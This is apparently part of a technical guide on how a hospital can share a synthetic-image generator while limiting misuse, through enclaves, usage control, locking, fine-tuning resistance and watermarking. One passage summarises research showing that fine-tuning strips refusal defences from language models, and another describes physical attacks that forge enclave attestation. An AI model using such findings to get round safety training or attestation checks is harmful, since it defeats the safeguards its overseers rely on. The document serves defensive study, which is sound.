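### Hardware enclaves

The company may want to run the generator on its own premises, for example because it doesn't want the hospital to see its code. A hardware enclave, also called a trusted execution environment, makes this possible without giving the company readable weights. An enclave is a protected part of a computer whose memory the rest of the machine, including its operating system and administrator, isn't supposed to be able to read. It works as follows:

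1. The hospital encrypts the weights and sends the file to the company, but keeps the key.
2. The company starts a program that the hospital has approved inside the enclave.
3. The processor calculates a hash of the program, a short code that changes if anyone alters the program. It signs the hash with a secret key tied to the chip. This step is called *attestation*.
4. The hospital checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the approved program. If they match, it sends the decryption key over a connection that ends inside the enclave.
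5. The program decrypts the weights, generates images and passes them to the company.

If the enclave is secure, the company can't copy the weights or fine-tune them, because the approved program has no function for doing so. The program can also count images and report the total to the hospital. It shouldn't rely on the computer's clock to enforce the end date, since the company could set the clock back. It's safer for the program to request permission from the hospital every week and stop if it gets no answer. The hospital can then end access by refusing the next request.

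An enclave could enforce part of the agreed purpose. The approved program could generate the X-rays, train the LN-1 detector on them and release only the finished detector. The company would never have the images, so it couldn't use them to build a second product or train a new generator. However, if training went wrong, its engineers couldn't look at the images to find out why, and the hospital would have to inspect the whole program and approve every update. The company would also need suitable processors, and its software might run more slowly.

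Ay and colleagues include enclaves among the established defences against a partner who tries to steal a model, but conclude that they don't yet provide complete end-to-end protection. Homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on data without decrypting them, doesn't rely on a protected chip, but it requires far more computation. The review treats it as only a partial defence for a model that answers requests online.

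Physical attacks are a particular concern because the company owns the computer. Recent research has shown that someone who can open a server and attach fairly cheap equipment between the processor and its memory can defeat several widely used enclaves. In some attacks, researchers recovered the keys that processors use for attestation. With such a key, the company could make an ordinary computer look like a genuine enclave, and the hospital would send it the key to the weights. Chip makers generally say that they don't design enclaves to withstand this kind of attack. The hospital could require the company to rent an enclave in an independent data centre, where the company's employees can't touch the hardware. That would help a great deal, but both sides would have to trust the data centre.

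### Usage control

If the hospital does let a folder of synthetic X-rays leave, it could try to attach rules to it. Ordinary access control decides whether someone may open a file. *Usage control* also restricts what they do with it afterwards. *Data usage control*, from the German research institute Fraunhofer IESE, compares this to lending a friend a car. Handing over the keys is access control, and after that the friend can drive anywhere. With usage control, the owner could limit the car's speed. Stopping the car suddenly once it had been driven too far would be unwise, but it could alert the owner and start reporting its position.

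*Usage Control in the International Data Spaces* (Eitel, Jung and colleagues, 2021) applies the idea to a system that companies use to exchange data. In its main example, a supplier sends information to a car manufacturer, which may use it to manage supply chain risks but not for purchasing, where it could use the information to bypass the supplier and buy from the supplier's own suppliers. The manufacturer must delete the data after 14 days.

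Each company exchanges data through a gateway called a connector. When a program on the manufacturer's side tries to use the data, a control point intercepts the attempt and sends the details to another component, which checks them against the rules. That component may look up more information, such as the user's role or location. It can then allow the use, block it, or allow it with a change, such as blurring the faces in a photograph.

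To enforce the 14-day rule, the system can delete the data automatically from the manufacturer's storage. It can also keep the stored data encrypted, let only the connector decrypt them, and destroy the key after 14 days. Destroying the key makes all encrypted copies useless, including any the system hasn't tracked. However, every use of the data has to go through the connector, which may slow everything down.

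Purpose is harder to enforce because software can't detect what somebody intends to do. Eitel and colleagues partly get around this by controlling where the data go. For instance, the manufacturer's risk-management program can receive the data, but its purchasing program can't. A program could also declare its purpose, but Eitel and colleagues consider it an open question how far anyone could trust the declaration. The hospital could similarly send its images only to the program that trains LN-1, though that might not help much if the company uses the same program to train its other detectors.

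The controls also have to cover every place the data go. A connector can't stop an application from saving its own copy, so the application needs a control point as well. Employees' computers need further controls to block printing and screenshots. All these controls take time to develop and test, use more computing power, and require someone to write the rules in a form that software can follow. In return, both companies can automate exchanges that they would otherwise handle by phone and email.

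Eitel and colleagues acknowledge that usage control works only inside systems that run the necessary software, and that even there a person can photograph the screen. They consider it almost impossible to stop a malicious administrator who has physical access to the machines, and they recommend combining the technology with contracts. Some of their tools only record what happens to the data, so they would provide evidence of a breach but not prevent it.

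Deleting the hospital's X-rays after 14 days would also not affect any successor generator that the company had already trained on them and moved to another computer.

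## Can the weights be made to work only for the agreed purpose?

Sometimes the company needs an ordinary, readable copy of the weights. For example, it may have to fine-tune the generator on scans from its customers' machines and have no enclave to do it in. The hospital can then try to limit misuse by changing the generator before sharing it. It could lock the generator with a secret key, train it to perform badly on other kinds of data, make it resist fine-tuning, or avoid teaching it anything the agreed purpose doesn't need. The lock and the resistance to fine-tuning mostly delay misuse. Limiting what the generator learns can permanently prevent some misuse, but it also makes the generator less capable.

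### Locking the generator with a key

A locked generator produces good images only when the user supplies a secret key. *PCDiff* (2025) defines this for diffusion models as a threshold on image quality. If Q(I) is the quality of an image I, and τ is the quality below which images stop being useful, then the lock should ensure that

Q(I) ≥ τ with a valid key, and Q(I) < τ with a wrong key or none.

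An owner can train a lock of this kind by minimising a sum of two terms:

L(θ, k) + λ · B(θ, k′)

Here θ stands for the weights. L is the ordinary training loss when the user supplies the right key k, so making it small keeps the generator useful. B is a penalty that grows when the generator makes good images with a wrong key k′, and λ sets how much the penalty counts.

The key can be a set of weights instead of a password. In *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (2025), the owner finds a small set of weights that strongly affect the model's behaviour, changes them until the model is useless, and keeps the original values as the key. In *ModelLock*, Gao, Sun and colleagues (2024) used a text prompt as the key. They gave the prompt to an image-editing model to alter the training pictures, for instance by giving them an unusual style, and fine-tuned another model on the results. That model then worked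 properly only on pictures edited with the same prompt. They tested it on classifying pictures and outlining objects in them, not on generating new ones. According to the survey *IP Protection in the Era of Visual Generative AI* (2026), locks for generators are still a small field, and safeguards of this kind are much less developed than methods for proving ownership afterwards.

A lock would help the hospital if the weights leaked without the key, for example if the engineer with the USB stick copied only the weights file. It does little to restrict the company, which needs the key to make images for its nodule detector. With the key, the company can also use the images for another product or give someone else both the weights and the key.

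Even someone without the key may get past the lock. *Public Diffusion Models, Private Images* (2026) points out that earlier key schemes for diffusion models assume the user can't see the weights, but a company that holds the file can. The paper proposes a scheme that works with public weights, but it only controls who can reconstruct a private picture from its encoded form. It doesn't stop anyone from generating new pictures.

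### Lowering performance outside the permitted domain

*Non-transferable learning* tries to keep a model accurate on one kind of data, called the permitted domain, and make it fail on others. In simplified form, training minimises

L(θ) − α · KL(θ) − β · MMD(θ)

L is the model's ordinary error on the permitted domain. KL measures how far its predictions on a blocked domain are from the correct labels. MMD, the maximum mean discrepancy, measures how differently the model represents the two domains internally. *Jailbreaking the Non-Transferable Barrier via Test-Time Data Disguising* (2025) explains that the minus signs mean training tries to increase both KL and MMD. The coefficients α and β set their importance.

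The original paper, *Non-Transferable Learning* (2021), applied this to image classifiers. In its largest drop on digit images, accuracy on a blocked dataset fell from 97.0% to 14.7%, with no significant loss on the permitted one. Another version worked only on permitted images to which the owner had added a special patch, and its accuracy on everything else was at most 42.7%. *Unsupervised Non-transferable Text Classification* (2022) combined the method with a key, so that ordinary users could classify one kind of text and paying members could unlock the rest.

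This isn't much use for a generator that makes only chest X-rays, because it has no other types of scan, such as mammograms, for the hospital to suppress. It is more relevant to a generator that covers several types of scan, but a domain is a kind of data, and the agreement limits what the company does with the data. A rival nodule detector needs the same chest X-rays as LN-1, so no choice of domain can permit one product and block the other.

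The restriction also disappears quickly if the recipient retrains the model. *SOPHON* (Deng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) used non-transferable learning to stop a classifier from recognising the pictures in one dataset. Fine-tuning on that dataset for 20 epochs raised the classifier's accuracy there from 10.3%, about chance level, to 84.4%, compared with 84.8% for an unprotected classifier. This is unsurprising, since the training objective does not account for further training.

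### Training against later fine-tuning

SOPHON adds that missing part by simulating the recipient's fine-tuning while the owner still has the model. Many later defences have the same two-level structure:

Upper level: choose θ to minimise L_keep(θ) + λ · R(θ′)

Lower level: obtain θ′ by starting from θ and taking K training steps that reduce L_adapt on the dataset D

The terms mean the following:

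- θ is the set of weights that the owner will release.
- L_keep is the generator's error on the permitted use. Keeping it low preserves ordinary quality.
- D is a sample of data from a use that the owner wants to block, such as mammograms.
- L_adapt is the loss that a recipient would try to reduce when fine-tuning for the blocked use.
- θ′ is the set of weights that the simulated recipient ends up with after K steps.
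- R is a penalty that is high when θ′ performs the blocked use well.
- λ balances the penalty against ordinary quality.

The owner makes a temporary copy of the generator, fine-tunes it on D, and measures how well the copy performs. The owner then adjusts the original weights to make the next simulated fine-tuning less successful. Between these rounds, the owner uses ordinary training on permitted data to repair the damage to quality. Deng and colleagues simulated 50 fine-tuning steps at a time and varied the settings, since the owner can't know which ones a recipient will choose.

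The choice of penalty affects whether training is stable. *IMMA* (2023), a defence for text-to-image models, maximises the loss that the simulated recipient is trying to minimise. For a diffusion model, that loss is the squared difference between the noise in an image and the model's estimate of it. Deng and colleagues show that its gradient grows with the error, so maximising it can make training unstable. They instead train the model to predict zero noise in images from the blocked domain, which leaves it unable to remove noise from them. With this penalty, the gradient shrinks as the model approaches the target.

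*GIFT* (Abdalla, Shaheen and colleagues, 2025) arranges the two levels differently. The lower level preserves quality on permitted images, and the upper level damages what the model has learned about the blocked subject, partly by pushing the model's internal activations towards random noise. It includes this step because a model that produces bad pictures of a subject can still contain information that helps it relearn the subject quickly.

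All these methods require the owner to specify in advance what to block and to have examples of it. That suits a developer worried about one kind of harmful picture, but the hospital wants to forbid every use except one detector, and it can't collect examples of all the others.

### How much extra training the defences withstand

The papers that introduced these defences report quite encouraging results. Deng and colleagues trained a diffusion model on small pictures of everyday things and tried to stop people from adapting it to faces. An unprotected model reached a loss of 0.457 on faces after one epoch, and a new model trained from scratch reached 0.490 after ten. The protected model was still at 0.705 after 20 epochs. Protection raised the model's loss on pictures of everyday things only from 0.478 to 0.500. Within that amount of training, someone who wanted a face generator would have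 done better to train a new model than to adapt the protected one.

A recipient can always start again from scratch, which limits what any such defence can achieve. Li, Pang and colleagues (2025) acknowledge this in *Patronus* and measure how much effort their defence adds. They protected Stable Diffusion against adaptation to sexually explicit images, and the protection held against anyone with fewer than 2,000 images and 500 training steps. Two earlier defences failed with 200 images and fewer than 20 steps. Ordinary image quality barely fell. On FID, which measures how closely generated images resemble a reference set (lower is better), Patronus scored 23.6 and the unprotected model 23.4. Still, 500 steps would be little obstacle to a company that routinely trains image models.

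Abdalla and colleagues found a similar limit when they tried to keep Stable Diffusion from learning van Gogh's style. Their defence blocked the style until about training step 600. When a simpler method was used to erase the style, the model relearned it by step 100. After step 600, the protected model produced pictures resembling the paintings in its new training set, but it couldn't apply the style to a different subject, such as a cat. IMMA resisted more strongly, but it also made the model worse at unrelated subjects and harder to fine-tune for permitted uses, which would be a problem for a company that needs to adapt the X-ray generator to its customers' machines.

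These figures come from tests that resemble the fine-tuning the defences had simulated. In *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested defences against different training. They trained protected and unprotected models in the same way to imitate a painter, then scored each defence by how much less closely the protected model matched the painter's style. A score of 0 means no protection, and a negative score means the protected model learned the style better.

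| Defence | Score when training matched the simulation | Score after one change to the training |
|---|---|---|
| IMMA, five painters | 17.6 to 23.6 | 0.8 to 5.1 |
| CLAMP, five painters | 18.4 to 40.1 | 1.2 to 23.8 |
| MIMA, average over four groups of painters | 20.8 | −5.3 |

CLAMP reshapes how fine-tuning proceeds over thousands of steps, and MIMA protects several painters at once. Even in the favourable test, most scores were below 25, so the protected models still imitated the painters to a considerable extent. Li, Wang and colleagues also tried preparing IMMA for the changes they planned, but its protection still fell. They conclude that the defences overfit, meaning they are tuned to obstruct one particular training run and leave the generator able to learn the blocked task in other ways.

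Some defences have a mathematical argument behind them, but it is weaker than it looks. These methods make the loss curve steeply in some directions and hardly at all in others. The ratio between the largest and smallest curvature is the condition number, κ. For a simple bowl-shaped loss with its lowest point at θ*, gradient descent with a suitable step size satisfies

‖θ_t − θ*‖² ≤ (1 − 1/κ)^t · ‖θ_0 − θ*‖²

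where θ_t is the set of weights after t steps. If κ is large, the right-hand side shrinks slowly. But as Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, point out, this is only an upper limit on the remaining distance, and the training may go much faster. Their own analysis finds that slow learning also requires small gradients near the released weights, so that each step achieves little. They used this to design a defence for language models. Their theory still assumes a bowl-shaped loss, which a real neural network doesn't have.

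The best evidence about longer training also comes from language models, whose developers want to stop people from removing refusals by fine-tuning. In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) tested six defences on four models at three learning rates. Each of the 72 runs lasted 3,375 steps on 9,000 harmful examples. The model ended every run more harmful than it was at release, by an average of 0.372 on a scale from 0 to 1. At the highest learning rate, the six protected versions of Llama-3.1-8B finished between 0.515 and 0.527, and the unprotected version finished at 0.528.

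Zloczower and colleagues attribute this to how owners build the defences. Each one protects the model against small changes or a short simulated attack, or links harmful learning to a loss of general ability. Nothing maintains that protection after release, and with enough training the weights move beyond the region where it works. The one partial exception was a defence called VAA, which kept harmfulness on the Zephyr model below 0.07 throughout. But the protected model was much less capable from the start, scoring 0.425 on general questions compared with 0.664 for the unprotected version. Some other runs left the attacker with a model that was more harmful but had lost general ability.

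*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar conclusion after testing 21 language models, five of them with added defences, against nine kinds of tampering. For every model, at least one kind raised harmfulness above 0.74 on the same type of scale while lowering the model's score on a general knowledge test by no more than a tenth. The defence TAR lowered the worst result by 0.12, but the untampered model scored only about 0.18 on the knowledge test with TAR, compared with 0.45 without it. *TamperBench* also cites a review which found that papers on these defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, whereas outside testers found that the best resisted several hundred.

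Defences did better against light training. When Hossain and colleagues limited the attack to 64 steps on mostly harmless data, a carefully tuned defence reduced harmfulness on one model from 0.56 to 0.07. A similar defence on the X-ray generator might therefore discourage an engineer who briefly tries to adapt it to mammograms, but it probably wouldn't stop a funded team committed to doing so.

### Leaving out what the purpose does not need

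The hospital could instead keep the generator from ever learning the unwanted material. The strongest evidence for this approach again comes from language models. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights after removing documents that might contain knowledge relevant to biological weapons. Their stricter filter removed 8 to 9% of the documents. These models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) about the missing subject, more than ten times the resistance provided by defences added after training. O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss of unrelated abilities. However, the models could still use the missing information if someone supplied it in a prompt.

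Image generators seem to relearn missing subjects more easily. *Opt-In Art* (2024) describes a generator trained only on photographs, with no paintings. After fine-tuning on a few examples of an artist's work, it imitated the style about as well as generators that had seen huge numbers of artworks. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025) found more generally that fine-tuning can reintroduce a category of pictures even if the owner's filter removed every example. Even the best filter tested missed 6% of the pictures it was meant to remove. Filtering also made the generators worse at related subjects, such as playgrounds when the missing category was children.

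One likely reason for the difference is that a body of technical knowledge contains many separate facts, whereas a painting style mostly rearranges shapes and colours the generator can already produce. In both cases, leaving data out can't stop the company from training the generator on new material, but the company has to find that material itself rather than get it from the hospital.

### A low-resolution generator for the hospital

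Suppose the hospital's original X-rays are 1024 pixels wide and 1024 high. It shrinks them to 256 by 256 and trains a new generator on the small versions alone. Each new pixel is the average of 16 old ones, and many different sets of 16 have the same average, so the fine detail is gone before training begins. Information theory expresses this as the *data processing inequality*. Let X be the original scans, Y the small versions, W the weights trained on them, and W′ the result of any further processing of those weights. If nothing else about the original scans enters along the way, then

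I(X; W′) ≤ I(X; W) ≤ I(X; Y)

where I(A; B) measures how much B reveals about A. No later training on the generator's own weights and outputs can recover detail that was missing from Y. The company could use an upscaling program to make the images look sharper, but the program would invent the detail or take it from other people's scans.

This works only if the hospital shrinks the scans before training. If it trains on full-size scans and shrinks the outputs, the detail may remain in the weights. The hospital should also start from random weights, because a generator adapted from Stable Diffusion would retain much of what Stable Diffusion had learned.

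How much the lower resolution harms the nodule detector depends on the size of the nodules it must find. If an X-ray covers an area 40 cm wide, a 6 mm nodule spans about 15 pixels in the original and fewer than 4 in the small version. A detector trained on the small images might find large nodules but miss small ones, which doctors often most want to catch early. The hospital and the company could train trial versions of LN-1 at several resolutions, test them on real scans, and choose the lowest resolution that still gives acceptable results.

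Another option is to keep the full resolution and generate only small patches around nodules, as two of the chest X-ray models in the medigan library do. Patches leave out most of the patient's anatomy and any swallowed ring in the stomach. But the detector would be trained on fewer examples of ribs and blood vessels that look like nodules, so it might raise more false alarms.

Before training a generator of patient records, the hospital could remove columns or make them less precise, such as by replacing dates of birth with ten-year age bands. A generator trained without postcodes can't reveal one directly. The remaining columns might still reveal removed information, as when a patient's diagnosis is clear from a drug that doctors prescribe for only one disease. Similarly, deleting an X-ray's "female" label doesn't remove the visible signs of the patient's sex.

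A low-resolution generator can also memorise its training images, and a small copy of a scan may be enough for someone to recognise a patient or work out that their scan was in the training set. The company could fine-tune the generator on its own full-size X-rays. Those X-rays would supply the fine detail, but the hospital's generator would still save the company work on the overall anatomy. If a rival nodule detector also works at 256 by 256 pixels, the company can train it on the same images as LN-1.

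## How can every output be made to carry a watermark?

Locks and low resolution don't stop the company from reusing X-rays that it had permission to generate. The hospital may still be able to recognise those X-rays later if each one contains a watermark. If the hospital generates the images itself, it can easily add the watermark by running every image through a watermarking program before sending it. If the company has the weights, it can generate images without running that program.

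Stable Diffusion's public code included a watermarking step of this kind, but users could remove it by disabling a single line (Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues, *The Stable Signature*, 2023).

### Why the mark has to be in the weights

If the company generates images from the weights with its own program instead of the hospital's software, only a watermark built into the weights will still appear in the images.

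| Where the owner adds the mark | How it works | Can a recipient with the weights leave it out? |
|---|---|---|
| After generation | A separate program alters the finished output | Yes, by not running that program |
| During sampling | The sampling code favours certain words, starting noise or candidate outputs | Yes, by using different sampling code |
| In the weights | Training changes the generator so that ordinary sampling produces marked outputs | Only by changing the weights |

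Some sophisticated methods fail this test. For example, an owner can hide a pattern in a diffusion model's starting noise and later recover it by working backwards from an image. But the company can start from ordinary noise instead, leaving no pattern to recover.

*Learning to Watermark in the Latent Space of Generative Models* (2026) develops two kinds of watermark, one that the owner adds to each output and one built into the model's weights, and recommends the second for open-source releases. The first is more flexible for a hosted generator because the owner can change the hidden message from one image to the next. However, a company that receives the model could remove the first kind by deleting a line of code. The second kind may not be permanent either, but removing it would require altering the weights.

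### Three ways to mark an image generator

Most of these methods hide a message b, a string of d bits (zeros and ones), using two neural networks. The encoder, Enc, takes an image x and returns an almost identical image that contains the message. The watermark decoder, Dec, reads the message back. Training the pair makes this sum small:

MSE(x, Enc(x, b)) + λ · BCE(b, Dec(Enc(x, b)))

MSE is the average squared difference between the pixels of the two images. BCE, or binary cross-entropy, penalizes misread bits, and λ sets the weight of that penalty. Developers often crop or compress the marked images during training so that the decoder learns to read damaged ones.

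The first way to mark a generator is to mark its training data. *Supervised GAN Watermarking for Intellectual Property Protection* (Fei, Xia and colleagues, 2022) describes a method that Yu and colleagues published in 2021. The owner marks every training image with the same message and then trains the generator as usual. The generator learns to reproduce the mark because all the training images have it, just as a generator of chest X-rays learns to produce ribs.

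This requires no change to the training method, but the hospital would have to retrain the generator to change the message. Training also includes no direct check that the decoder can read the mark in the outputs. In four comparisons with a 100-bit message, the decoder read between 93% and 99% of the bits correctly.

Fei and colleagues' own method adds the missing check and works on a finished GAN. They freeze the watermark decoder, attach it to the generator's output and continue training the generator with the loss

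L_G + γ · E[BCE(b, Dec(G(z)))]

L_G is the generator's ordinary loss, and γ sets the importance of the message. Whenever the decoder misreads an image, training adjusts the generator's weights to make the message clearer. This extra training took 1,000 to 3,000 steps, compared with 200,000 to 400,000 for the original training. The decoder then read about 99% of the bits correctly in generated faces, bedrooms and flowers.

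Stable Signature, from Fernandez and colleagues, applies the same idea to latent diffusion models. These models remove noise from a compressed version of an image, and a final network expands the result into pixels. The owner fine-tunes only this final network. At each step, the original and fine-tuned versions of the network expand the same compressed image. The loss adds the errors in the message to a measure of how different the two results look. Fernandez and colleagues needed only 100 steps with four images each, which took one minute on a single graphics processor (GPU).

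The third way, Pivotal Tuning Watermarking, doesn't need any training images. Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023), in *PTW*, embed a mark as follows:

1. Train a watermark decoder for the particular generator, to learn where it can hide bits with the least visible change.
2. Copy the generator and freeze the original, called the pivot.
3. Give both versions the same random input z, so that they produce matching images.
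4. Adjust the copy so that its image contains the message but still looks like the pivot's image.
5. Repeat with new inputs, then release the copy and keep the pivot and decoder private.

If θ₀ stands for the frozen weights and θ for the adjustable ones, step 4 reduces

LPIPS(G(z; θ₀), G(z; θ)) + λ · BCE(b, Dec(G(z; θ)))

LPIPS uses a trained neural network to estimate how different two images would look to a person. Earlier methods that trained a marked generator from scratch could take more than a GPU-month. Lukas and Kerschbaum estimate that training takes 929 to 1,456 GPU-hours for face generators at 1024 by 1024 pixels. Their own method takes about half an hour, plus about two hours to train the decoder.

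Fei and colleagues had already avoided training from scratch. The more distinctive advantage of this method is that it works without the scans, so the hospital could add a mark even if it had deleted the training set.

### How many matching bits are enough?

Suppose the hospital finds a suspicious X-ray online. The watermark decoder always returns d bits, even if the image has no watermark, so the hospital has to compare them with its own message. For an unmarked image, each bit should have a one-in-two chance of matching. If the bits are also independent, the chance of k or more matches is

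P(X ≥ k) = Σ C(d, i) / 2^d, summed over i from k to d

where C(d, i) is the number of ways to choose i of the d bits. This sum is called a binomial tail. For one image and a 48-bit message, it gives the following false positive rates:

| Matching bits required | Chance that an unmarked image passes |
|---|---|
| 24 of 48 | 56% |
| 30 of 48 | 1 in 18 |
| 36 of 48 | 1 in 2,800 |
| 41 of 48 | 1 in 3.2 million |
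| 44 of 48 | 1 in 1.3 billion |

The right threshold depends on how many images the hospital checks. If it searches 10 million unrelated images and requires 41 matches, it should expect about three false alarms. Requiring 44 matches would reduce the chance of any false alarm to less than 1%.

A strict threshold can still catch most marked images. Stable Signature detected 99% of unmodified outputs at a false positive rate of one in a billion. Fernandez and colleagues calculated that rate mostly from the formula, because measuring such a rare error would take billions of images. Lukas and Kerschbaum used a much looser threshold of 26 matches out of 40, which about 4% of unmarked images would pass. That may be adequate for comparing methods, but one image passing it isn't enough evidence for the hospital to accuse anyone.

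Several images together can provide strong evidence even when each one provides very little. For n images, the hospital adds up the matches and uses n × d in place of d. Suppose heavy compression has damaged some X-rays so much that only 60% of their bits match. With one image, at least 29 matches out of 48 would happen by chance about 1 time in 10. With ten images, the chance of at least 288 matches out of 480 is about 1 in 150,000. With 20 images, the chance of at least 576 out of 960 is about 1 in 3 billion.

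This calculation can go badly wrong if the decoder tends to return certain bits from unmarked images. For example, if its bits matched the hospital's message 55% of the time on unmarked X-rays, 1,000 X-rays would produce about 26,400 matches out of 48,000 bits. The formula would give a near-zero probability of this happening by chance. Fernandez and colleagues found that their decoder's bits were biased and correlated on unmarked images, so they added a mathematical correction.

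The risk may be greater for chest X-rays, because they look so alike that the decoder could make the same errors repeatedly. The hospital should therefore measure the decoder's error rate on a large set of unmarked X-rays, both real and from other generators, before relying on the formula. It should also decide which suspicious images to test before seeing their scores, because testing 1,000 and adding up only the best 20 would make the calculation invalid.

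### What the mark costs in image quality

A longer message provides more evidence but usually changes the images more. In Lukas and Kerschbaum's tests, a 40-bit message worsened FID, the measure of image quality used earlier for Patronus, by about 0.3 points for small face images. For face images of 1024 by 1024 pixels, 40 bits again did little harm, but 100 bits worsened one generator's score by almost 3 points. The effect was larger for pictures of animals, where a 100-bit mark became just visible. Fernandez and colleagues found that their 48-bit mark did not affect FID.

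These results don't show whether the marked X-rays would train a good nodule detector, because all three papers tested everyday images such as faces and bedrooms. On faces, Lukas and Kerschbaum's mark made its strongest changes around the eyes and mouth, since the decoder had learned to use the most detailed parts of the picture. On an X-ray, the strongest changes might fall on the lung tissue where a nodule would appear. A change too small for a person to notice could still affect a detector, and FID might not reveal it. The hospital could check by training one version of LN-1 on marked images and another on unmarked ones, then comparing them on real scans.

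### Marking text through word choices

A hospital might also want to share a language model that writes synthetic radiology reports. Language models generate text one token at a time, scoring each possible next token. In a well-known 2023 method, Kirchenbauer and colleagues use a secret key and the preceding tokens to select a "green" part of the vocabulary, then add a small bonus δ to the scores of green tokens. A detector with the key can then count the green tokens in the finished text and find more than chance would predict.

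The sampling code adds this bonus, so a recipient with the weights can leave it out. Recent methods try to make the model favour green tokens by itself.

Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi (2026), in *OpenStamp*, change the model's last layer. This layer normally multiplies h, the numbers that represent the text so far, by a matrix U to calculate the scores. OpenStamp replaces U with U + ΔW, so the new scores are Uh + ΔWh. The second term provides the bonus. To make it depend on the text, OpenStamp builds ΔW from three matrices:

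ΔW = G · S · P

P rearranges h so that passages with similar meanings have similar values. S uses the result to choose among several prepared green lists, and G adds the bonus to the tokens on the chosen list. The selection is imperfect, so the model may partly follow several lists at once. Because similar passages lead to similar lists, rewording a sentence is less likely to remove the watermark.

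To test a text of T tokens, the owner compares the original and marked models using a log-likelihood ratio:

(1/T) · Σ log [p_marked(x_t | earlier tokens) / p_original(x_t | earlier tokens)]

The score is higher when the marked model would have been more likely to write the text. OpenStamp detected at least 99% of marked texts at a 1% false positive rate, with little loss of quality. But unlike in the matching-bits test, the distribution of scores for unmarked text depends on the author or model that wrote it, so the owner has to set the threshold using examples.

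The owner must also keep the original weights private, since anyone with both versions could subtract one from the other to recover ΔW. So OpenStamp can't protect a model whose unmarked weights are already public. If the hospital adapted a public model, it would need to check that the original last layer wasn't still available.

Another option is to train a model on text from a marked one, so that it learns to produce the same watermark. The new model may learn the watermarking rule imperfectly, which makes detection less reliable because the detector still tests for the exact rule. Xue, Zhao and colleagues (2025) measured this in *OpenMarkX* using AUC, the chance that the detector scores a marked text higher than an unmarked one. AUC fell from 0.99 for the original marked model to 0.84 for the model trained on its text.

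OpenMark trains the rule and the language model together. A small network calculates the bonuses, and training adjusts it towards patterns that the language model can learn. The owner keeps this network as the detector, which averages the bonuses for the tokens that appear in a text. OpenMark detected 92% of marked texts at a 1% false positive rate.

A stronger mark also makes text less fluent. In one of Xue and colleagues' comparisons, doubling the bonus raised AUC from 0.84 to 0.99 but also raised perplexity from 4.1 to 5.0. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, and lower perplexity usually means more natural writing. Text marked with OpenMark had, on average, 20.5% lower perplexity than text marked with the strongest earlier method.

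te Lintelo, Wu and Picek (2026), in *WoE Wrote It?*, use a feature of mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many smaller networks, or experts. The owner secretly selects a few experts and trains them to favour green tokens. In one model, the three chosen experts were among 1,020 possible ones. To test a text, the owner runs it through a private copy of the marked model, finds where the secret experts were active, and checks whether green tokens follow more often than expected.

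Across eight models, this detected an average of 92.5% of marked texts at a 1% false positive rate. Accuracy on standard tests fell by only 0.4%, but perplexity rose by 14%.

These error rates are much higher than those for images. At a 1% false positive rate, a hospital that checked 10,000 unrelated reports would wrongly flag about 100. Radiology reports may be particularly hard to mark because their many stock phrases leave the model few choices of words. The hospital would probably need to test a large collection of reports together.

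### Choosing among several rows in a table

Altering individual values is risky in a table of patient records. A small change to a pixel may be harmless, but a small change to a diagnosis code can turn it into a different disease or a code that doesn't exist. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *MUSE*, avoid editing values by generating several candidate rows and keeping one:

1. The generator produces m candidate rows.
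2. For each candidate, a program selects a few columns and combines their values with a secret key.
3. The result works like a coin toss, giving each row a score of 0 or 1. The same values and key always give the same score.
4. The program keeps a row with the highest score and discards the others. It breaks ties at random.
5. It repeats this until the table is full.

With two candidates, a row has a 75% chance of scoring 1, compared with 50% without the watermark. The owner detects the mark by averaging the scores across the table. For N rows, Fang and colleagues show that the chance of an unmarked table scoring higher than a marked one is at most

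exp(−(N/2) · (0.5 − 0.5^m)²)

For 300 rows and two candidates, this is about 1 in 12,000. A table of 100 rows needs four candidates for similar protection.

The scores have no obvious relation to what the values mean, so selecting rows by score shouldn't favour a particular type of patient, provided the values vary enough. In tests on several public datasets, MUSE detected every marked table of 100 rows at a false positive rate of 0.1%. On census data, the marked rows were as useful as unmarked ones for training a prediction model, but they were easier to distinguish from real data. They scored 0.883, compared with 0.996 for unmarked rows, on a scale where 1 means indistinguishable.

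MUSE suits a hospital that keeps its generator and releases the ten synthetic datasets that El Emam and colleagues recommend. The hospital can choose the rows before release, without changing the generator. If it gave away the generator instead, the recipient could keep the first row every time and produce tables without a watermark.

*Distortion-Free Semantic Watermarks for Black-Box Generative Models* (2026) applies a similar idea to images. It uses an image encoder that gives separate outputs different values but edited versions of the same picture similar ones. In a test through OpenAI's image service, with eight candidates for each output, a marked batch of five images scored higher than an unmarked batch 97.8% of the time. Like MUSE, this method could work for a hosted X-ray generator, but a company with the weights could skip it.

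### What EU law asks of those who release weights

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act has required machine-readable marks since 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 AI Act*, the requirement applies to providers of AI systems that generate synthetic audio, images, video or text, and people must be able to detect that the content is artificial. Systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to Faegre Drinker's *EU AI Act Commission Confirms Transparency Code of Practice as Adequate* (2026).

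The duty applies to AI systems and does not directly cover models, as the law firm Paul Weiss explains in *EU Finalises Transparency Rules for AI-Generated Content*. A hospital that shares only a file of weights therefore probably doesn't have to mark the outputs, but a company that turns those weights into an image-generating product probably does. The hospital might have to as well if it also supplied software that made the generator ready to use. Releasing that software as open source wouldn't avoid the duty. Reed Smith's *Transparency obligations for AI-generated content* notes that open-source systems remain covered, while the guidelines treat open-source components such as models separately.

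The guidelines also encourage model developers to build in marks voluntarily, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. The European Commission approved the draft text on 20 July but said it would apply only after formal adoption in all EU languages (*Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission*, 2026).

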